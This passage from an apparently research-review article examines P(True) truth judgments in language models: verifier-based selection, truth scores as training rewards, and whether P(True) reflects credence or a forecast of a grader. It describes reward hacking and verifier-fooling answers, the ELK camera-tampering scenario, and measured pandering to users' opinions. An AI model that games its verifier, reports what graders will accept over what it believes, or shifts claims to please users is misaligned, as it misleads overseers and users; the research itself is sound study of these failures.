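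Log-odds distinguish these candidates, though small differences may be noise. When the researchers ran the same prompts twice, the log-odds typically changed by 0.2 to 0.5 on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and negligibly on the other models. Log-odds also don't make the extreme values believable as probabilities. A probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> for "No" would imply one mistake in ten billion such judgments. At these extremes, the score still ranks answers but doesn't give the chance that an answer is right.

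### Selection against majority voting

Majority voting submits the model's most common answer. It needs no verifier, but it fails when that answer is wrong. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B answered each of a set of MATH problems many times, it produced at least one right answer to 98% of them, but a majority vote was right on only about 43%.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared a trained verifier with a majority vote over 32 answers per problem on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. It counted only problems with both right and wrong answers. The majority vote chose wrongly on 24.7% of them and the verifier on 3.1%. The verifier's advantage was concentrated on problems where right answers were in the minority. This verifier did not use a truth query, so the result shows how much a good verifier can gain, and P(True)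 may gain less.

Iyengar derives a formula for how far an imperfect verifier can get. Suppose each sampled answer has probability *a* of being right and accepted, and probability *s* of being accepted at all. If the program submits a random accepted answer, its chance of success with *N* samples is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl(1 - (1-s)^N\bigr)$$

As *N* grows, the success rate approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 20% of the samples for a question are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then *a* = 0.18 and *s* = 0.26, so the success rate is 0.48 with four samples and can't exceed 0.69 with any number. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 0.96. It is still 0.93 if this stricter verifier also rejects half the right answers, because there are plenty of samples to replace them. *Shrinking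 the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point, that precision matters more as the number of samples grows.

If a program samples many answers and submits the one with the highest score, its accuracy is limited by the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, and the scores of typical answers matter little. In *UniScale* (2026), a verifier's scores averaged 0.88 for right answers and 0.60 for wrong ones, but the wrong answers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, so many wrong answers would outscore a typical right one.

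In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how good a verifier must be to select answers better than a vote does. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Hou selected among them with an exact grader, reversing its verdicts at random at a fixed rate.

| How the answer was chosen | Share right |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0.209 |
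| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Exact grader | 0.772 |
| Grader with 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| Grader with 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 |
| Check of the answer's format only | 0.213 |

Selection did better than voting when the verifier was wrong 10% of the time, but much worse when it was wrong 30% of the time. Many of the truth judgments in earlier sections were wrong more than 30% of the time.

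Combining scores with votes is often more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest score. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), choosing the highest-scoring of 128 answers was on average more than 10 percentage points less accurate than weighted majority voting. Earlier, Cobbe and colleagues found that a vote among the top three to five of 100 solutions worked better than taking the top one.

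The best verifier on one test can do worse than a simpler one on another. Iyengar compared the verdicts of eight language models with Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers. The answers Weaver chose were right on 86% to 93% of MATH problems, compared with about 81% for those the language models chose. On GPQA's science questions, Weaver reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single verdict. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that verification did not help, and sometimes hurt, when the majority vote was already close to the best possible result. It helped only when the verifier was clearly stronger and came from a different model family.

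A judge from a different model family may help because related models tend to share mistakes, apart from any preference for their own text. Unrelated judges also share some mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, fewer wrong answers were accepted by most judges, and using nine verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

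Shared errors also make an average of many verdicts less informative. Agreement among judges would be strong evidence that an answer is right if their mistakes were independent, but judges who share mistakes may nearly all agree only because an error is persuasive. Sampling more verdicts then gives a more precise estimate of the judges' common opinion without bringing that opinion closer to the truth.

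### Truth judgments as training signals

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used a truth judgment as the score for robots. They showed a model the video of a robot up to time *t*, together with a statement that the video shows a completed task, and computed

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t)$$

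For videos of successful attempts, a good score should rise over time. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average rank correlation between score and time was 0.94, compared with 0.32 for an older method that asks the same model to estimate progress as a number. Chen, Harrison and colleagues then trained robots to imitate recorded demonstrations, giving each step a weight of $e^{\beta(r_t - r_{t-1})}$ up to a maximum. On six tasks, these robots did better than robots trained without the weights. The best result was 10 successes in 10 trials, against 7 in 10, though the sample is small.

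With β = 1, the weight is the ratio of successive probabilities. A step that raises P(True) from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a weight of 2, but one that raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 gets 1.01. A saturated score therefore stops giving information about progress. When Kwok and colleagues ran TOPReward with another Qwen model, the score saturated early in many videos, and the rank correlation was only 0.57. Their 20-level score had a rank correlation of 0.97 on the same videos. Adding a version of that score to the usual reward let Qwen3-8B reach the same accuracy on MATH with about 10% fewer training steps.

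Some rewards resemble P(True) without measuring belief that an answer is true. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) bases its reward on a verifier's confidence that a response matches a reference answer, so a response could get a high reward for matching a wrong reference.

Training tolerates some errors that ruin selection. Hou used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and gives answer *i* the advantage

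$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\hat\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves $A_i$ unchanged. Unlike best-of-N, though, GRPO isn't immune to every increasing rescaling, so P(True) and its logarithm can train a model differently.

If a grader reverses its verdict at random with probability ε, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε. The noise shrinks the difference to 1 − 2ε, but right answers still get more reward on average if ε is below 1/2. Training with 10% of verdicts reversed kept 91% of the possible gain in accuracy in one run and 106% in another, while selecting answers with the same noise kept 57%. The experiment used a very small model and two runs. Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which don't average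 out.

Truth judgments can also train a model's own stated confidence. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, published in April 2026, a model states its confidence *c* in an answer. A frozen copy judges the answer and several alternatives, and a softmax turns those judgments into a normalized confidence *c*\*. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* then trains the model toward

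$$\hat c = c + 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{clip}(c^* - c,\; -0.15,\; 0.15)$$

where clip limits the difference to the given range. If the model states 0.90 and the normalized judgment is 0.30, the target is 0.825. Training happens while the model is answering questions, needs no labels, and pauses when the kind of question stays the same. The table shows the results over 2,000 questions from four tests.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, normalized P(True) | ECE, after training | AUROC, stated | AUROC, normalized P(True) | AUROC, after training |
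|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

Training cut the calibration error of stated confidence by 56% to 78%. Afterward, stated confidence was better calibrated than the signal used to train it, but it ranked answers worse than that signal for every model, and worse than before training for three of the four. The models seem to have learned roughly how confident to be in general, and less about which answers deserved more confidence.

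The method depends heavily on the quality of the training signal. On Qwen2.5 3B, normalized P(True) was worse than stated confidence, so the model had nothing useful to learn from it. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on the agreement among its sampled answers instead of P(True), its calibration error rose to 0.432.

### Answers that fool the verifier

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as the number of candidate solutions grew to 400, then fell. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. A wrong answer with an unusually high score may be rare, but the program submits it whenever it outscores the right ones.

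Selecting the highest-scoring of many sampled answers can also make a perfectly calibrated score miscalibrated. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and the model always answers them correctly with a P(True) of 0.9. The other half are hard, and it always answers them wrongly. One in nine of these wrong answers also gets 0.9, and the rest get 0. The score is perfectly calibrated for single answers, because 90% of answers that score 0.9 are right. But with 32 samples per question, 98% of the hard questions have at least one wrong answer that scores 0.9, so only 51% of the selected answers with this score are right.

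Reading a selected answer's score as a probability requires testing such scores on selected answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this by computing expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score separately for those answers.

A stronger generator can have a similar effect. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At the same cutoff, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when he set a separate cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. A score of 0.9 from the same verifier can therefore mean different things for two generators.

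Reinforcement learning changes the generator in whatever direction raises the score. When Hou rewarded answers only for having the right format, 97% of the model's answers had that format after training. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, while training with the exact grader raised it to about 44%. A reward based on P(True) can fail in the same way if some feature, such as confident wording, raises the verifier's score without making answers more accurate. As the generator learns to produce that feature, more of its wrong answers get high scores, and calibration measured before training no longer applies.

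## Is the probability credence in the claim or a forecast of a grader's verdict?

Calibration tests compare P(True) with labels from a grader, which may be a person with an answer key, a program that compares strings, or a second model. All of these graders make mistakes, so P(True) could be the model's credence in the claim or its forecast of whether a grader would accept the claim.

Kadavath and colleagues described P(True) both ways in 2022. Their glossary defines it as the probability a model assigns to the proposition that a particular answer is correct, which is a credence. Elsewhere they write that the query asks whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", which makes the probability a forecast of human judgment. The two can differ because what humans accept is usually, but not always, true.

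For base models, the prompt favors reading the probability as a forecast of the grader's verdict. A base model predicts how a text continues, and each worked example in the 20-shot prompts ended with a label taken from the test. The best prediction for the next label is therefore the probability that the same source would mark the answer "True", taking into account any mistakes that source tends to make.

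### Reporting knowledge or predicting a human's conclusion

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, drew this distinction for a more general problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions might tamper with the camera, so that the video looks good even though the diamond is gone. Since the predictor forecasts the misleading video correctly, it seems to have information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

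People can train the reporter only on cases they can grade confidently, and two very different reporters would get all of these right. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to the problem, calls them the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". A direct translator puts the predictor's information into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that. If the tampering is undetectable, the direct translator reports it and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on flawless answers does not favor either policy.

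One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example in response to changes in the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator can also get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this version of the simulator is also simpler than a translator.

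When a language model is asked whether a statement is true, P(True) could be its credence in the statement or its forecast of a grader's verdict. On the credence reading, P(True) is the answer of a direct translator, which reports what the model believes. On the forecast reading, it is the answer of a human simulator, which predicts what a human would judge.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a model has a credence *c* in a claim, and a grader accepts a share *a* of true claims and a share *b* of false ones. The model should then expect the grader to accept the claim with probability

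$$f = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

If a model's credence in a claim is 0.2 and the grader accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the forecast probability that the grader accepts the claim is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43. The next table gives forecasts for this lenient grader and for a careful one who accepts 99% of true claims and 2% of false ones.

| Credence | Forecast, lenient grader | Forecast, careful grader |
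|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Calibration against the lenient grader's labels favors a forecast of the verdict over credence in the claim. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in each of 1,000 claims, and 200 of them are true. The grader accepts 190 of the true claims and 240 of the false ones, 430 in all. Against these labels, a model that reports 0.20 looks underconfident by 23 percentage points, and a model that reports 0.43 looks perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.298 for a report of 0.20 and 0.245 for a report of 0.43. Against the actual truth values, the scores are 0.160 and 0.213, so the report of 0.20 does better. Training a verifier on the grader's labels therefore pushes its P(True) for these claims toward 0.43.

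If the grader never errs, *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the forecast equals the credence. Good calibration against reliable labels therefore supports both readings equally.

AUROC can't distinguish the credence from the forecast either if the grader's error rates are the same for every claim, because the forecast then rises with the credence and both rank the claims identically. The rankings differ only if some claims fool the grader more easily than others, for instance because they are confidently worded or repeat a popular misconception.

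The formula also shows that the model could have a credence even if P(True) is a forecast, because *c* is one of the quantities a good forecaster needs. Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can recover it as (0.43 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.2. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a related point in reply to critics who argue that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict text. They argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches the goal. Natural selection favors reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth in order to predict text or a grader's verdicts, though it wouldn't need to if it could predict the verdicts from surface features alone.

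### Correct feedback doesn't guarantee honest answers

If the labels are all correct, the model's credence in a claim and its forecast of the grader's verdict are equal on the labeled cases, but the labels don't determine what the model does elsewhere. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a theorem about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They describe a training environment as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, whose variables include the agent's decisions and its reward. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences these measurements, but nobody measures it, so the developers can't check answers about it or base the reward directly on it.

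In this framework, an agent is a rule that specifies how to behave after every possible change in the environment, and it is robustly capable if that behavior earns the highest expected reward after every change. An honest agent reports its own beliefs. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and one that predicts the evaluation are both robustly capable, so such feedback can't be used to distinguish them, and training may produce either.

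To adapt one of their examples, suppose the developers check answers about wind against an instrument that works throughout training and later jams at "no wind". An honest agent and an agent that predicts the evaluation give the same answers in training. After the instrument jams, the honest agent, if it knows about the fault, estimates the wind from the other measurements, while the other agent answers "no wind".

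The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't estimate how often real training produces each kind of agent. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Even a perfect calibration score on a perfectly labeled test would therefore not show whether P(True) is credence in the claim or a forecast of a grader's verdict when the claim is one the graders couldn't have checked.

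### Tests that could separate the readings

A useful test needs claims that a grader would probably judge incorrectly, such as popular misconceptions. If most people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that forecasts popular opinion should give the claim a high P(True), while a model that has learned that the claim is false and reports its credence should give it a low one.

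Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions, when the questions had lettered options. In that format, larger models didn't do worse than smaller ones, though they had in other formats. This is evidence that the probability isn't a forecast of majority opinion. But the people who wrote the answer key knew about the misconceptions, so a model that forecasts a careful examiner's verdict would do just as well as one that reports its own credence. The models also chose among options rather than judging single claims.

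A bad result would also be ambiguous. TinyLlama's truth judgments on TruthfulQA ranked answers worse than chance, which could mean that the model was forecasting popular opinion or that it had learned the misconceptions and believed them. The test is informative only if there is separate evidence that the model knows the truth, such as a correct explanation in another conversation of why the Great Wall isn't visible from space.

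Herrmann and Levinstein explain why ordinary test sets do little to show whether a model tracks truth. Researchers need settled, unambiguous claims, so they can't include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or most claims about the future. Among settled claims, truth largely coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, true and believed by most Westerners, or accepted by scientists, so a model that tracked any of these instead would also score well.

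Graders with known errors allow a more precise test. A program that checks only the final number accepts faulty solutions, and one that compares strings rejects correct answers in unexpected words. Researchers could show a model examples labeled by such a grader and see whether its P(True) reproduces the mistakes. They could also use negations. If a grader's error rates are the same for both statements, the forecasts for a claim and its negation add up to

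$$\bigl[c\,a + (1-c)\,b\bigr] + \bigl[(1-c)\,a + c\,b\bigr] = a + b$$

For the lenient grader, the sum is 0.43 + 0.82 = 1.25, whatever the model's credence is. Sums above 1 are common in consistency tests, but a preference for the word "True" would also cause them. The forecast reading would have better support if the sum moved to the predicted *a* + *b* when the researchers changed the grader.

An experimenter can also change the grader in the prompt. Suppose one version of a truth query says that a specialist will grade the reply, and another says that a member of the public will. With the error rates in the table and a credence of 0.2, a model that forecasts the verdict should answer about 0.21 to the first prompt and 0.43 to the second, while a model that reports its credence should answer 0.20 to both. Giving the model evidence that the grader hasn't seen would be a similar test, since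 it should change the model's credence but not its forecast.

The closest experiment among those covered here changes the apparent opinion of the user. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 factual propositions, in which the user seemed more or less convinced of the proposition. They excluded prompts that contained new evidence. Two language models then judged how much support each prompt and each reply expressed, as a probability. For each proposition, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

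$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{reply}) = \alpha + \beta\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{user})$$

where logit is the log-odds of a probability. The Pander Score is 100 times the average β. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion has no effect on the reply, and 100 means that the reply's log-odds move as much as the user's.

Among current flagship models, the scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a model that would express a probability of 0.50 to a neutral user expresses about 0.40 to a user who puts it at 0.20 and 0.60 to a user who puts it at 0.80. When the user assigned a task that presupposed the claim instead of discussing it, the flagship models' scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19.

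So several models change how much support they express depending on their audience, while a credence should change only with new evidence. But the user in these prompts isn't a grader, and the scores come from ordinary prose. A model might have learned to soften its wording to be polite and still give every user the same P(True).

### One number behind many decisions

If P(True) or a stated probability reflects something stable in a model, it should predict what the model does in other tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) tested this for stated probabilities, using 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

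For each case, they put 16 separate questions to a model. Three asked how probable the event was, in different formats, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes/no decision *j*, they used

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

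where $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model decides "yes" and $\beta_j$ how strongly the decision depends on *z*. They estimated these values on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Giving *z* two dimensions instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities summarized their other answers less well.

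Good prediction alone doesn't rule out the forecast reading, because a stable forecast of a grader's verdict could also produce many of the answers. Smolin and Wilder's test, which uses decisions with stated stakes, is more informative. They described the same decision as acting if the probability is above one third, as choosing whether to act when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. A model with a credence of 0.2 should decline to act under all three descriptions. If it stated 0.43 because it was forecasting a grader's verdict, its decisions wouldn't match its stated number.

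The decisions of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined in detail, implied thresholds closest to the instructed ones. The weaker models had thresholds that depended on the description, and these models often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. For strong models, stated probabilities and decisions seem to be on nearly the same scale. Still, both are text, and a model that predicted a sensible person's answers to all 16 questions would show the same agreement. The study also didn't measure P(True), which can differ a lot from a stated percentage.

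For the two models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the weights alone don't fix a single credence, because part of the belief depends on the particular conversation. They had each model begin reasoning about a case several times, then asked it for a probability repeatedly after each beginning. Differences between the beginnings typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case.

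A credence should also rise with evidence for the claim, fall with evidence against it and stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now old. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 without evidence, 0.986 with good evidence, 0.875 with evidence for a wrong answer and 0.861 with evidence taken from an unrelated question. Irrelevant text lowered its confidence slightly more than contrary evidence did. Confidence measured by token probabilities or sampling also rose with good evidence, but it tended to rise too when the "evidence" was a lucky guess or a vague memory.

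Kim and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, which is a weakness because evidence can change the answer. On mathematical word problems, contrary evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have adopted the wrong answers that the evidence supported. Asking whether a fixed claim is true, with and without the evidence, would show whether the model's credence in that claim moved in the right direction.

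### Queries against probes

If a model forecasts a grader but also has a credence, the credence might be detectable in its activations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes of the activations with the models' own answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are tiny by today's standards. Some researchers had found that probes were slightly more accurate than the models' answers and had likened this to lying. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, but a probe trained on its activations favored "no".

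Liu and colleagues used yes/no questions taken from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true or false factual statements (CREAK). For BoolQ and CREAK, they renormalized the model's probabilities over "true" and "false". The probe was a linear classifier trained on labeled answers. They also tried a weighted average of the two scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J.

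| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

If a misleading forecast hid the model's credence, there should be many cases in which the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. The probes were also better calibrated. Averaging the query and the probe improved results on SciQ, which suggests that each captured information the other missed and that the probe wasn't simply detecting a truth that the query distorted.

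The probes also had the advantage of training on labeled answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, querying it outperformed probing the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but did 1.7 points worse on BoolQ. Later experiments with larger models found a bigger advantage for probes on obscure facts, though those probes were also trained on labels.

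A probe trained on a grader's verdicts also learns to predict those verdicts. If the grader accepts 30% of false claims, the probe's best output for a claim with a credence of 0.2 is again 0.43. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* looks for patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when the model's output is false. This helps only if the patterns still track the truth on claims where the training labels would have been wrong.

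### Is "True" an assertion?

A person who sincerely asserts something presents it as a belief. That is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together (Moore's paradox). The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet. A model that replies "True" because a grader would call the statement true is more like someone reading aloud than someone sincerely asserting a belief.

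In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026, *Assertion and Belief*) tested 12 models on paradoxical sentences, in which a speaker states something and then denies believing it. Across 200 propositions, the models overall judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When a character named Robin read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, the models' acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences in the same setting.

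Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what a speaker could say in various states of mind. If her evidence supported a claim but she believed the opposite, the models had her assert what she believed. But when they had to infer a speaker's state of mind from the paradoxical sentence, they accepted that this speaker might have said it. A listener who reasoned from the models' own answers about what speakers say would have ruled her out. The models seem to have recalled a rule about the paradox, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts.

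The models therefore know a good deal about what assertion requires of people. But every question in the experiment was about Robin, so it didn't test whether the models' own "True" meets that requirement.

### What would count as a credence

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model a belief.

- *Accuracy*: it should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know.
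- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and probability, stay the same under rewording, and extend to combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model should draw on it to produce its output.

Earlier work showed that accuracy alone is too weak a test of credence. A probe that was over 80% accurate on simple facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the tests included negated sentences, even after some training on negations. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe could be tracking what most Westerners believe, which could be roughly coherent too.

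These criteria apply to internal representations, while P(True) is an output. It can meet the first three to some degree, though its uneven results on consistency tests are evidence against coherence. It can't meet the fourth by itself, because a number read off at the end of a computation doesn't guide that computation. Meeting it would require an internal state that determines P(True) and also affects other behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who altered the activations that seemed to represent truth and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed to match. Marks and Tegmark also found that the activations represented truth somewhat differently for positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

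Criteria like these don't fully distinguish credence in the claim from a forecast of a grader's verdict. A forecast of a careful scientist's verdicts would also be accurate, fairly coherent and uniform, and a model could use it when writing. It would fail only on claims that the scientist gets wrong, and researchers usually have no reliable labels for those either.

Keeling and Street doubt that any rule converts token probabilities into credences. They reject three candidates as measures of credence: the probability of "Yes" alone, the total for all affirmative replies, and that total after renormalization. Renormalization discards replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude toward the claim just as "Yes" does. They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.70 for "Yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one number.

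The practical effect is small in that example. If "No" has the remaining 0.18, renormalizing gives 0.80, while counting "probably" as anything from half a "Yes" to a full one gives between 0.76 and 0.82. The objection matters more when hedged replies have most of the probability, which is less likely when the truth query offers only two options.

Keeling and Street raise another objection, which applies to any readout. Equivalent questions can get different Yes/No probabilities, so any rule has to favor one wording. They also don't accept successful probes as proof of credences. A successful probe shows that a model has information about truth, but the state that carries it might not be belief-like. It could even be something like a desire, if the model's desires happened to match the truth.

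### The same gap in people

Asking a person how confident they are doesn't measure credence directly either. People also contradict themselves when a question is framed differently, and they are imperfect at turning vague beliefs into exact numbers. Smolin and Wilder, who make both points, conclude that researchers should infer a belief from many answers and not treat any single answer as the belief itself. Keeling and Street similarly allow that people tend to report numbers near their credences, but that any one report is unreliable.

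People forecast graders too, as when a student gives the answer the teacher expects. Economists elicit credences with payments based on the Brier score: someone who reports *x* receives $1 − (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and $1 − *x*² if it is false. The expected payment is highest when *x* equals the person's credence. But if a fallible grader decides whether the claim counts as true, the person earns most on average by reporting the probability that the grader will rule it true. With a credence of 0.2 and the lenient grader, reporting 0.20 earns 70 cents on average and reporting the forecast, 0.43, earns 75 cents.

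Researchers can base a person's payment on whether an event happens rather than on a grader's verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this doesn't work for models, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. People also share an evolutionary and cultural history that helps them interpret one another. But researchers can read and alter every activation in an open model, and it starts each new conversation in the same state. They can ask it about the same claim a thousand times, with a different grader in each prompt, without any reply depending on earlier ones.
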